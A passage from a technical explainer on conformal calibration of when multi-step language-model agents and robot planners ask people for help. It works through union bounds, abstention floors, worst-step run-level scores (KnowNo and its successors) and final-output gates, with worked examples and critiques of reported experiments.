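Zhang and colleagues warn that their certificate covers the accepted set as a whole, "not a further-selected subset", which can concentrate high-loss actions. The steps in fully accepted runs are such a subset. To address this, Zhang and colleagues certify the set of actions that the complete policy executes directly, after all its other rules have applied. They also take only one action from each calibration run, because actions in the same run depend on each other.

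A similar remedy helps when a run stops at its first abstention. Gate t then only handles runs that passed all earlier gates, and the designer can certify its selective risk on those runs. An error at step t still has to be weighed against the filtering by later gates, but no longer against the filtering by earlier ones. With the same 1% and 90% figures, the bound becomes

> 1% × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) / 0.9¹⁰ = 16.8%.

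The last step adds at most 1% to this total, but the first step can add as much as 2.6%. This is because the nine later gates can remove correct runs while keeping the runs in which the first step was wrong.

To use either bound, the owner needs a reliable lower limit on the share of runs that pass every gate. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) write selective risk as the ratio E[AL]/E[A], where A is 1 if the system answers and L is the loss. They explain that this ratio is harder to bound than an ordinary error rate because its denominator is random, and they certify a minimum acceptance probability together with the risk.

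For a chain of gates, the denominator is the probability that a run passes every gate, which can be estimated without labeling any answers. If 140 of 400 trial runs pass every gate, the 95% lower confidence limit on this probability is about 31%. Setting each P(Aₜ) to 1, which avoids having to estimate it, gives a bound of 10% / 31%, or about 32%. The ten risk certificates and the acceptance estimate each have some chance of being wrong, and those chances add as well.

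The owner could instead treat "all ten gates accept" as one acceptance decision and count errors directly among the labelled runs that pass. This avoids assuming the worst case about where the errors fall, but it would use only about 35 of every 100 labelled runs.

### How requests for help accumulate

A gate that rarely asks can still make unattended runs rare. If each step triggers a question with probability q, independently of the others, a run of T steps contains at least one question with probability 1 − (1−q)ᵀ:

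| Chance of a question per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

For half of all 100-step runs to finish unattended, each step may trigger a question only 0.7% of the time.

This calculation keeps q fixed, but q rises when a fixed error budget covers more steps. In the earlier model of a two-answer step, each of ten gates had a 1% error budget and asked in 37% of cases. If the gates ask independently, only about 1% of runs finish unattended. The accepted-and-wrong rate is still at most 10%, but dividing 10% by 1% gives a limit far above 100% on the error rate among accepted runs, which is not useful.

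Dependence between steps changes how many runs contain a question, but not the average number of questions per run. If each of ten steps triggers a question 10% of the time, the average is one question per run. With independent gates, 65% of runs contain a question. If the same difficult runs trigger every gate, only 10% of runs contain questions, and each of those has ten. If no two gates trigger on the same run, every run contains exactly one question. Under any pattern of dependence, adding a step can't reduce the share of runs with a question if the other gates stay the same.

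Clustered questions also lower the bound on the error rate among accepted runs. If all ten gates accept the same 90% of runs, the bound is 9% / 90% = 10%. The owner's original sum of ten selective risks is correct only in this case.

### The abstention floor for whole runs

Suppose the designer drops the step gates and puts a single gate at the end, which accepts or rejects the finished run. If the agent is wrong too often without a gate, even a perfect gate must reject many runs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. With μ as the error rate without a gate and α as the permitted error rate among accepted outputs,

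> P(abstain) ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α), whenever μ is above α.

For the proof, let p be the share of runs that the gate accepts. The accepted runs contribute at most αp to the total error rate, and the rejected runs contribute at most 1 − p, reached if all of them are wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives the floor.

For an agent with twenty independent steps, each wrong 5% of the time, the end-to-end error rate μ is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 358 are right. To keep errors to 5% of accepted runs, the gate can accept at most about 377 runs, made up of those 358 and 19 wrong ones. It has to withhold the other 623, so the floor on the share of runs withheld is 62%.

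Only a gate that ranks runs almost perfectly gets that close. Suppose a gate rejects 90% of wrong runs and 10% of right ones. It accepts about 323 right runs and 64 wrong ones, so 17% of accepted runs are wrong. To reduce that error rate to 5% while rejecting 10% of right runs, it would have to reject more than 97% of wrong ones. A gate that rejects at random can meet the target only by rejecting everything.

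Kotte checked the floor on single model outputs, such as lists of names extracted from a text. With a target of 10%, a 72-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with an average loss of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%. The check covered 159 combinations of model, dataset and target in which the average loss μ exceeded the target α. Neither the 35 certified gates nor an ideal gate abstained less than the floor.

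A simpler formula, 1 − α/μ, failed for the ideal gate in 156 of the 159 cases. It would require the twenty-step agent to withhold 92% of its runs. The formula gives the share of runs a *random* gate must reject to keep the accepted-and-wrong rate at α, which is a weaker guarantee. A perfect gate can meet that guarantee by withholding μ − α, or 59%.

The floor assumes that the gate can only accept or reject, that it leaves the agent's outputs unchanged, and that μ describes the runs on which the gate will be used. It doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Independence matters here only for calculating μ. If all twenty steps always failed together, μ would be 5% and the floor would be zero. An owner who estimates μ from data must also allow for sampling error. With 1,000 labelled runs and a δ of 5%, Kotte's correction lowers the floor by about 4.5 points, to 58%.

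A more accurate agent lowers the floor. At 1% error per step, μ is 18% and the floor is 14%. Retrying failed steps can also lower the floor, but only if the retries reduce μ.

Mid-run correction avoids the floor because a person can repair one step and let the run continue. Suppose the twenty-step agent has ideal gates, which withhold only wrong outputs, and people always correct the withheld outputs. To keep the error with help at 5%, the gate at each step can let through a wrong output in about 0.25% of runs, so it must withhold the output in about 4.75%. People would then answer 0.95 questions per run on average, or correct 950 steps in 1,000 runs, and every run would finish. If people instead redid the 623 rejected runs from the start, they would work through about 12,460 steps.

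The saving comes from less work per run, however, because the share of runs that involve a person barely changes. Every run that would have failed without gates and now succeeds must contain at least one correction, so at least μ − α = 59% of runs need one. With the ideal independent gates above, the figure is 62%.

That saving also depends on the agent asking in time. Lin and colleagues note that handing over to a person is most valuable before the agent takes an irreversible action. If the invoice agent has already paid the wrong supplier, asking a question at the filing step can't prevent the error.

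## Robot planners that ask for help: calibrating on whole runs

The bounds so far combine separate guarantees for each gate. A designer can instead calibrate on complete runs to get one threshold that covers all the steps together. Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 with a robot planner called KnowNo, and several later planners reuse their method.

### Planning as a multiple-choice test

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. At each step, KnowNo works as follows:

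1. A language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few solved examples. It then writes four different actions the robot could take next.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the five options A to E in random order.
3. The model names the right option with a single letter. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
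4. Every option whose confidence reaches a calibrated cutoff goes into the prediction set.
5. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

A person who picks "an option not listed here" supplies the action. This fifth option extends the guarantee to tasks for which the model never proposes a good action.

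Scoring single letters matters because the probability of a whole sentence falls as the sentence gets longer, so a short wrong action can outscore a long right one. Ren and colleagues tested this in a simulated task with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. The planner asked for help in 79% of cases when it scored letters and in 100% when it scored whole sentences.

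### Why calibrating on single steps fails

Split conformal prediction applies directly to a task with one step. For a longer task, pooling the labelled steps from all runs into one calibration set would violate the method's assumption that cases are exchangeable, because the prompt at step two contains the action from step one, and the robot's actions determine what it sees next. Even if the steps were exchangeable, the guarantee would apply only to an average step and would imply little about the whole run.

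Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) show in *ENCP* how badly pooling can fail for agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. One of their scores gives each possible move the total probability of the moves ranked above it, so the top-ranked move always scores 0. If the right move ranks first in a little over 70% of the calibration steps, a tolerated miss rate of 30% puts the threshold at 0. The prediction set then contains only the top move, and the agent never asks for help. This happened with two of the four navigation models they tested.

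### Scoring a run by its worst step

KnowNo treats each run as a single data point. A labelled run is a sequence of prompts with the right action for each, and every prompt shows the situation after the right actions at all earlier steps. Let fₜ be the model's confidence in the right action at step t. The score of the run is

> s = 1 − min(f₁, …, f_T),

so it depends only on the step where the model had least confidence in the right action. The designer then finds the threshold q with the usual conformal recipe, using the run scores and a tolerated failure rate ε. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its score is at most q with probability at least 1−ε. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

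This defines a prediction set of whole action sequences, namely those whose lowest confidence is at least 1−q. The robot can't compute that set in advance, because it has not yet seen the later prompts. Ren and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to. The lowest of several numbers reaches a cutoff exactly when all of them do:

> min(f₁, …, f_T) ≥ 1−q  if and only if  f₁ ≥ 1−q, f₂ ≥ 1−q, … and f_T ≥ 1−q.

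The same equivalence holds for any other sequence of actions. The robot can therefore apply the cutoff 1−q at each step, using only the current prompt, and the sets it builds combine into exactly the run-level set. This would not work with average confidence, because high confidence at a later step could offset low confidence at an early one, and the robot would have to decide the early step before knowing the later confidence.

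The proof must still connect these sets to what the robot does. If the robot always acted correctly, then with probability at least 1−ε, every right action in the resulting run would reach the cutoff. When this holds, the first set contains the right action, so the robot either takes it without help or gets it from a person, assuming that people answer correctly. The second prompt is therefore the same as in the correct run, and the same argument applies at each later step. Inputs that appear only after a mistake can therefore arise only in the remaining cases, which have total probability at most ε.

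### An example with 19 runs

The invoice agent's earlier gate for budget accounts, calibrated on 19 old invoices, kept an account if its probability was at least 0.29. Suppose the owner now also labels the supplier and the purchase order for the same invoices. These are the four runs with the highest worst-step scores:

| Calibration run | Supplier | Purchase order | Account | Worst-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
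| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The other 15 runs score at most 0.64. With ε = 0.10, the threshold is the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18th smallest score, which is 0.84. A candidate now survives at any of the three steps if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.16. A new invoice for a train ticket might go like this:

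| Step | Top candidate | Second candidate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.95 | 0.03 | Acts |
| Purchase order | 0.81 | 0.15 | Acts |
| Account | 0.72 (Travel) | 0.18 (Training) | Asks |

With the old cutoff of 0.29, the agent would have booked the ticket to Travel without asking. The new cutoff leads to an extra question, but it ensures that all three sets contain the right answer with probability at least 90%, averaged over calibration draws.

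The union bound could not produce a useful gate from these 19 invoices. An equal split allows each step a 3.3% error rate, which would set the threshold at the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19 scores. The union bound needs at least 29 labelled runs, whereas run-level calibration at 10% needs nine, however many steps a run has. Run-level calibration does require a right answer for every step of each run. Ren and colleagues spent about four hours labelling 400 multi-step examples.

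### When several actions are acceptable

More than one action may be acceptable at a step, such as bringing Coke or Sprite when a person asks for a soda. KnowNo is then designed to produce a set that contains at least one acceptable action. During calibration, the label at each step is the acceptable action the model is most confident in. If the robot may pick up three blocks in any order, for example, the acceptable runs form a tree with six branches, and calibration follows only the branch these labels select. That branch has one correct action per step, like an ordinary run, so the proof above still applies.

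The guarantee follows only if the robot stays on the branch that calibration scored. Whenever the robot asks for help, the person must therefore choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. Ren and colleagues show the options in order of confidence and ask the person to take the first acceptable one. Someone who picks the Sprite when the model ranks the Coke higher has made a good choice, but the run continues along a branch that calibration never scored, and the guarantee no longer follows. Following the ranking seems a lot to ask of people who have no reason to care about it.

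A robot can also meet its target by guessing correctly. In one of KnowNo's kitchen trials, the instruction didn't specify which drawer the soda should go in. The prediction set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a stricter score, the model's lowest confidence in *any* acceptable option at any step. The set must then contain all the acceptable options, so an ambiguous instruction should lead to a question. This lowers the cutoff and makes the sets larger.

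### The multi-step hardware test

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items onto two plates. A simulated person liked 14 of the 28 possible toys, mostly the healthy ones, and disliked the rest. The prompt gave the person's opinion on only ten toys, so the planner often had to guess or ask. The target success rate was 75%.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with two simpler planners. Simple Set adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level, with no conformal calibration. They chose that level in simulation so that Simple Set's plans would be right as often as KnowNo's. The other planner always takes the top option and never asks for help.

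| Planner | Right plans | Completed tasks | Options per set | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo and Simple Set were each tested in 50 trials. KnowNo's 76% corresponds to 38 correct plans, and the arm failed once to pick up or place an item. With 50 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 63% to 86%, so the result is consistent with the 75% target but can't closely confirm the guarantee.

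KnowNo involved a person in 92% of runs. Only four of the 50 finished unattended, although the planner without help was right 41% of the time. By the argument in the previous section, a person has to correct at least 34% of runs to bring the failure rate from 59% down to 25%. If each run has three decisions, and each decision has an independent 58% chance of triggering a question, 93% of runs would contain at least one question. This is close to the observed 92%, so the questions were apparently spread across runs instead of clustering in a few difficult ones.

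These figures come from PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how often a planner built on a current model would ask for help. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model. In a single-step kitchen task with an 85% target, Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the letters D and E regardless of the options. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM 2-L.

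The kitchen task also shows a limit of the guarantee, which covers plans but not movements. With PaLM 2-L, 87% of plans were right, but the robot carried out its actions successfully only about 86% of the time. It completed 76% of tasks, well below the 85% target.

### What the worst step costs in long runs

A longer run has more steps that could be its worst, so the threshold rises with length. With ten independent, equally hard steps and a 90% target, each step may miss 1.05% of the time, as in the earlier product form, instead of the 1% allowed by the union bound. In the earlier two-answer model, this lowers the average number of questions per run from 3.7 to 3.6. Questions therefore still accumulate in long tasks under run-level calibration. It saves many questions only if misses at different steps tend to fall in the same runs, because the union bound doesn't account for that overlap.

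Calibrating on whole runs removes the need to divide the error budget by hand. In the earlier example of nine easy steps and one hard one, equal budgets led to 0.37 questions per run and a tuned split to 0.24. If the steps are independent, a single worst-step cutoff leads to about 0.22. Each easy step then misses in about 0.6% of runs and the hard step in about 5%, without anyone having to set those rates.

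This is because all steps share the same cutoff c. Lowering it slightly at one step makes the planner also ask about cases where the less likely answer has probability c. Each added question prevents an error with probability c, whichever step it comes from, so moving budget between steps does not help.

This depends on a confidence of 0.2 meaning the same thing at every step. Suppose the model is badly overconfident when it matches purchase orders, and gives the right order a probability below 1% in more than one run in ten. The shared cutoff then drops below 1% at every step, and the agent asks about suppliers and accounts that are almost certainly wrong. The owner would do better to send every purchase-order match to a person and calibrate the other steps without that one.

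Ren and colleagues state that their sets are the smallest possible on average if the model's confidences are true probabilities. But the theorem they cite requires a sequence's score to reflect its probability, and the lowest step confidence doesn't. A sequence with step probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a total probability of 25%, and one with 0.45 and 0.95 has 43%, yet a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the first and drops the second, more likely one. Smaller sets are also not quite the same as fewer questions, and they mention minimising the number of questions directly as future work.

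Runs of different lengths can share a threshold, but the guarantee then holds only on average across them. Suppose half of an agent's runs have two steps and half have 18, and every step misses independently at the same rate. An overall failure rate of 10% can then mean that 2% of the short runs fail and 18% of the long ones do. An owner who cares about the long runs should calibrate them separately.

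### Making each choice easier

One way to reduce the number of questions a robot asks on long tasks is to give the model easier choices. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called HERACLEs. The user writes the mission as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "deliver the pen, but only after delivering a drink", and describes the sub-tasks inside the formula in plain language. A conventional planning program picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions for it, one at a time, from 17 options. The score of a calibration run is still the model's lowest confidence in a right action at any step of the mission.

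They compared HERACLEs with KnowNo on 111 delivery missions with up to six sub-tasks. The last two columns show the help rates:

| Language model | Target | HERACLEs | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 24% | 71% |

At the 90% target, HERACLEs completed 93.3% of missions with Llama 2 and 91% with Llama 3. The comparison slightly favors HERACLEs because its user has already done part of the planning by writing the formula. That work also reduces how often the planner asks for help. When Wang and colleagues wrote one four-delivery mission as formulas with progressively fewer sub-tasks, the help rate rose from 10% with four sub-tasks to 35% with three, 50% with two and 85% with one. The deliveries were the same each time, so the rise came mainly from harder decisions, not longer runs.

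Without any help, Llama 3 planned 89.7% of the missions correctly and Llama 2 about 81%. But at a 90% target, Llama 3 asked for help more than twice as often as Llama 2, even though it had almost reached that target alone. Its confidence was evidently worse at separating right actions from wrong ones. A designer who wants fewer questions therefore can't choose a model by accuracy alone.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea to teams of robots. In their system, S-ATLAS, the robots take turns, and each picks from its own 28 possible actions given what the others have already chosen. A single planner choosing for everyone would face 784 combinations with two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ with 15. The worst-step score is the lowest confidence over all robots and all time steps, so one threshold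 covers the whole team's plan.

On 110 household missions with up to 15 robots, S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 planned 94.6% correctly at a 90% target and asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. At that rate, 15 robots making ten decisions each would ask about seven questions per mission. For teams of two using Llama 2-7b, S-ATLAS needed help with 29% of decisions and a single central planner with 88%. Each central decision covers both robots, so these rates overstate the gap. Two independent decisions at 29% would produce at least one question about half the time, which is still far below 88%.

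Both systems can retry before asking a person for help. HERACLEs requests a different sub-task from the planning program, and S-ATLAS can let the robots choose again in a different order. The proofs don't fully address these retries. A robot that retries until one option remains is selecting for sets that look certain, and the conformal guarantee does not cover that selection. For example, suppose the first order gives a set with two actions, one of them right, and the second order gives a single wrong action. The robot takes the wrong action and fails, although asking for help after the first order would have prevented the failure. The mission success rates for S-ATLAS come from tests without retries.

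### Training a model to ask less

KnowNo calibrates a language model without changing it. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that its prediction sets more often contain a single action. The training loss combines the usual term, which raises the probability of the right action, with a second term that penalises the model when, roughly, both the right action and the strongest wrong action reach the conformal cutoff. Since the cutoff changes as the model learns, the training program regularly recomputes it from the worst-step scores of 400 calibration missions.

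CoFineLLM fine-tunes Gemma 3-1B, a small Google model, to move objects around in a simulated grid with six possible actions. Before training, the model needed help at every step. The table compares CoFineLLM with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the first part of the loss. The CoFineLLM results for all targets come from one model, trained for a 95% target.

| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
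|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced the help rate from 100% to 12.7% at the 95% target. The conformal term lowered it by another three percentage points, but this benefit nearly disappeared at the 96% target. Success rates with help were always between 96% and 99%, so the sets were often more cautious than the target required. Wang and colleagues also tested 80 missions with new objects and a differently shaped grid. CoFineLLM asked for help at 6% of steps and ordinary fine-tuning at 11.7%. Both kept success rates above 95%, even though the calibration missions came from the old setting.

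A designer who trains a model this way should set the final threshold on fresh runs. Training has already used the first calibration set to shape the model, so scores on that set may be better than scores on new missions.

### Successors from 2026

The navigation method of Feliren and colleagues also uses one worst-step score per run, but first divides each step's score by 2 − p, where p is the model's probability for its top move. The effective threshold is 1.6 times as high at a step where p is 0.4 as at a step where p is 1, so the set can grow when the model is less confident.

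Over 300 random splits of routes from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Whole-route coverage was lower when the calibration routes came from familiar buildings and the test routes from new ones. Average per-step coverage still met its targets in that setting, but this is a much weaker result because a route can contain a miss even when most of its steps are covered. The method also lets an operator choose how large a set may get before the agent asks for help. For example, if the agent acts on its top move whenever the set holds two or fewer moves, it can take a wrong action even though the right one was in the set.

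Yuan and colleagues address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Their robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, then chooses among descriptions of those outcomes and an extra option that none of them does the job. If only that extra option passes the cutoff, the robot asks a person to take over the controls, and the system later learns from the correction. If several options pass, the robot asks a question in words, which takes less human effort.

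They called the model two or three times per task, calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, and aimed for 85% coverage. In a cup-sorting task, people had to intervene in 6% of time steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the control policy triggered the request. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. Learning from corrections changes the movements the robot proposes, so the designer has to recalibrate after each round.

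*CPNav* (2026) applies calibrated action sets to robots that search unfamiliar places for an object, a task for which earlier methods mostly calibrated the decision to stop. *CompCPZ* (2026) returns to separate guarantees. It breaks a manipulation instruction into parts, calibrates each type of part on its own data and combines the results with the union bound. A designer can then combine known parts in a new order without labelling whole runs of the new task. A worst-step threshold doesn't allow this, because it is valid only for runs like those in its calibration set.

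## One threshold for a whole pipeline or its final output

KnowNo's worst-step score also works for a fixed pipeline, in which the same models always run in the same order. Kotte applies the idea to text pipelines in PASC (Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal), which calibrates the largest score over all stages. A designer can also ignore the stages and put a single gate on the final output. Neither approach requires splitting an error budget, but they differ in the data they need and in how much the owner can learn from them when something goes wrong.

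### Calibrating the largest score

Let s₁, …, s_K be the scores of the K stages on one input, where a high score again means a bad fit. PASC then works as follows:

1. Run the whole pipeline on n calibration cases and record every stage's score.
2. Keep only the largest score from each case.
3. Set the threshold q from these n numbers with the usual conformal recipe.
4. On a new input, apply q at every stage, and accept the run only if no score exceeds it.

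The method relies on the same equivalence as KnowNo, written for a maximum:

> s₁ ≤ q, s₂ ≤ q, … and s_K ≤ q  if and only if  max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q.

If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that all K scores pass is at least 1−α and, if there are no ties, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Both bounds hold regardless of how the stages depend on each other.

KnowNo seems to have reduced joint coverage to a maximum score with a formal theorem before PASC, which Kotte presents as the first method to do so. KnowNo scores a run as 1 minus its lowest confidence, which is the largest of the per-step scores, and its 2023 paper proves the same guarantee. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) cites several other conformal papers that take a maximum of scores, and traces the idea to a 1993 method for testing many hypotheses at once.

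Setting a joint threshold mainly requires having every stage's raw score on the *same* calibration cases. If three suppliers each certify their own model at 99% on their own data, the pipeline's owner can't derive a joint threshold from those certificates and has to use the union bound instead. Replacing one model also means recalibrating the whole pipeline.

### When stages use different scales

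A shared threshold only makes sense if the same score is about equally bad at every stage. Suppose one stage's score is a distance between 0 and 40, and the next stage's is 1 minus a probability. The distance will nearly always be the larger number. If the threshold q comes out at 25, the guarantee still holds, but the second stage keeps every candidate because none can score above 1.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, ran into this problem when forecasting movement, where errors grow with time. With equal weights, the last time step dominates the maximum, and the regions for the early steps become far too large. They therefore multiply each step's error Rₜ by a weight wₜ and calibrate

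> R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T).

The forecast region at step t then has radius q/wₜ. An optimiser picks non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise the relevant quantile of R.

The weights and the threshold need separate calibration sets. The optimiser lowers the scores of the runs used to fit the weights, so a new run's score would tend to rank higher among them than it would by chance. The conformal argument requires every rank to be equally likely, and it holds when the threshold is calculated from runs that the optimiser did not use.

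In a pedestrian simulation with 20 time steps and a 95% target, Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 runs to choose the weights and 596 to set the threshold. Over 100 trials, whole-run coverage averaged 95.6%, compared with 99.5% for the union bound, and the regions were much smaller than the union bound's. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, average coverage was 95.3%, compared with 99.3% for the union bound. Using more of the jet runs to choose weights made the regions slightly smaller, but coverage then varied more between trials because fewer runs were left to set the threshold.

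Using ranks avoids the scale problem without a second dataset. Timans and colleagues replace each calibration score with its rank among the scores from the same stage, then take the largest rank across stages for each calibration case. If the conformal quantile of those largest ranks is r, each stage's threshold is its r-th smallest calibration score.

Taken literally, this recipe can fall short of its target because it ranks the calibration cases without including the new one. For example, with one calibration case, two independent stages and a 50% target, both new scores fall within their thresholds only 25% of the time. Raising every threshold by one rank restores the guarantee. This correction is tiny when there are hundreds of calibration cases and a few stages.

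### The three-stage text experiment

Kotte tested PASC on the pipeline that recognises, links and types names, using news text and 18 possible types. The main experiments used 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences. These are the average joint coverage rates over five random splits:

| Target | Separate calibration | Union bound, equal split | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
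| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte emphasises the middle row, where PASC beats the union bound by three points, but I would not read much into that lead.

The biggest problem is that the experiment measures coverage as the share of sentences the gate accepts, which would be 100% for a gate that accepted everything. All three scores use the model's predicted answer instead of the correct one, so a wrong tag passes entity recognition if the model is confident in it. The reported 96.4% coverage means only that the gate accepted 482 of 500 sentences.

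The same problem affects the test on unfamiliar text. Kotte applied the news thresholds to 500 tweets and 500 Wikipedia sentences, where PASC and the union bound both reached 100%. With these scores, 100% means the gate accepted every sentence, whether or not the output was right, but Kotte treats it as robustness.

Even as an acceptance rate, PASC's 96.4% is higher than the theorem predicts. With 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, a 90% target should give between 90% and 90.1% on average. PASC's result was also identical at the 90% and 95% targets, which suggests that many calibration sentences share the same largest score and that both targets set the threshold at that score. PASC's three-point lead over the union bound is therefore overshoot, since both methods guarantee at least 90% and the union bound came closer to that target.

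Kotte reports that prediction sets averaged 1.083 candidates under all three methods, and argues that the extra coverage therefore did not require larger sets. But this equals the average for the third stage alone, so it probably leaves out the first two stages.

At the 80% target, PASC's coverage was only 76.6%. A lack of exchangeability between the calibration and test sentences is a more likely cause than the one Kotte gives, that the distribution of maximum scores becomes flat at high α, because the theorem holds at every α. When Kotte pooled the entity-recognition scores and reshuffled them 200 times, coverage at the 95% target averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The actual split gave 90.6%, more than three standard deviations lower. The same mismatch would explain why a tuned union-bound split reached only 83.4% when it should have guaranteed 90%.

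The experiment also provides little evidence about dependence between stages. With separate thresholds at the 90% target, entity recognition alone passed 86.0% of sentences in one split, and all three stages together passed 86.5% on average. The other two stages evidently rejected almost no additional sentences.

Kotte's synthetic test extends the pipeline to six stages. Joint coverage under separate calibration fell from about 90% with one stage to about 53% with six, while PASC stayed near its target. The drop matches 0.9⁶ = 53%, so the synthetic stages behaved as if they were independent. With independent stages, an equal union-bound split would have given about 90.4% joint coverage, so joint calibration could improve on it very little.

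The theorem still holds, but its guarantee covers correctness only if the designer scores the *right* answer at each stage during calibration, as KnowNo does.

### Gating only the final output

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calibrate a single gate that submits or withholds a model's finished answer. The model makes one attempt, called a rollout, at each maths problem, within a fixed limit on output length. The gate's score measures how improbable the tokens (word pieces) in the answer text were under the model, averaged over the least probable 10%.

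The method treats a problem and its entire output as one unit. A wrong formula in line two may make every later line wrong, but that dependence is within one unit. The proof requires only that the problems be exchangeable and that the same frozen model handle each one independently. The same argument applies to an agent's run with tool calls, so ToolChain-CRC can allow any dependence between steps.

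The gate limits the share of all problems that end with a wrong submission. Suppose there are n = 300 labelled problems and the tolerated share is α = 0.065:

1. Compute j = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ = ⌊301 × 0.065⌋ = 19.
2. Sort the scores of the *wrong* calibration answers, starting with the most confident.
3. Set the cutoff at the 19th of these scores, and submit a new answer only if its score is strictly below the cutoff. If there are fewer than 19 wrong answers, submit every valid answer.

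At most 18 wrong calibration answers can pass. With the new problem added to the 300 calibration problems, each of the 301 can be treated in turn as the new one, with the cutoff computed from the other 300. A wrong answer passes only if at most 18 other wrong answers are at least as confident, so at most 19 of the 301 problems can have a wrong answer that passes. The actual new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the expected rate of wrong submissions is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

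Chen and Li tested this on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Without the gate, the model submitted right answers to 29.3% of problems and wrong answers to 30.3%. With the gate, the figures were 16.7% and 5.8%. The gate met the target, but about 26% of the submitted answers were still wrong, and it withheld more than 40% of the model's right answers.

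The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration draws. Of 36 combinations of model, length limit and target, 28 met their target on the test problems. Over 2,000 random re-splits at the 6.5% target, the average rate of wrong submissions was 6.3% on Omni-MATH and 6.4% on a second dataset.

Limiting the error rate among *submitted* answers takes much more data. With ten candidate cutoffs and 90% confidence, certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 44 accepted calibration answers, even if all of them are right. On Omni-MATH, certification using Chen and Li's score succeeded in only three of 72 attempts, all at a 30% error target.

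### Gating a debate between models

Final-output gating suits systems whose parts influence each other heavily. In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Many such systems stop when the models agree, but the models can lead each other to a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports four-round debates between three models on multiple-choice questions from eight subjects. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models initially disagreed, 469 ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

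Each model assigns a probability to every option, and the program averages these probabilities across the models. Their gate then uses split conformal prediction to turn the averages into a prediction set. As before, the system acts only when the set contains a single option. The models don't need to be well calibrated or independent, because the threshold depends only on the averages.

At a 95% coverage target, the final-round sets held several options in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the models all agreed on a wrong answer, and in 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where they agreed on the right one. A plain rule that acts when the top averaged probability reaches 95% did almost as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong cases and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal gate's advantages are its coverage guarantee and the list of plausible options it gives the reviewer. That list can be long. In law, the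 final sets averaged 6.9 of ten options, and only 6.2% of questions ever reached a single answer.

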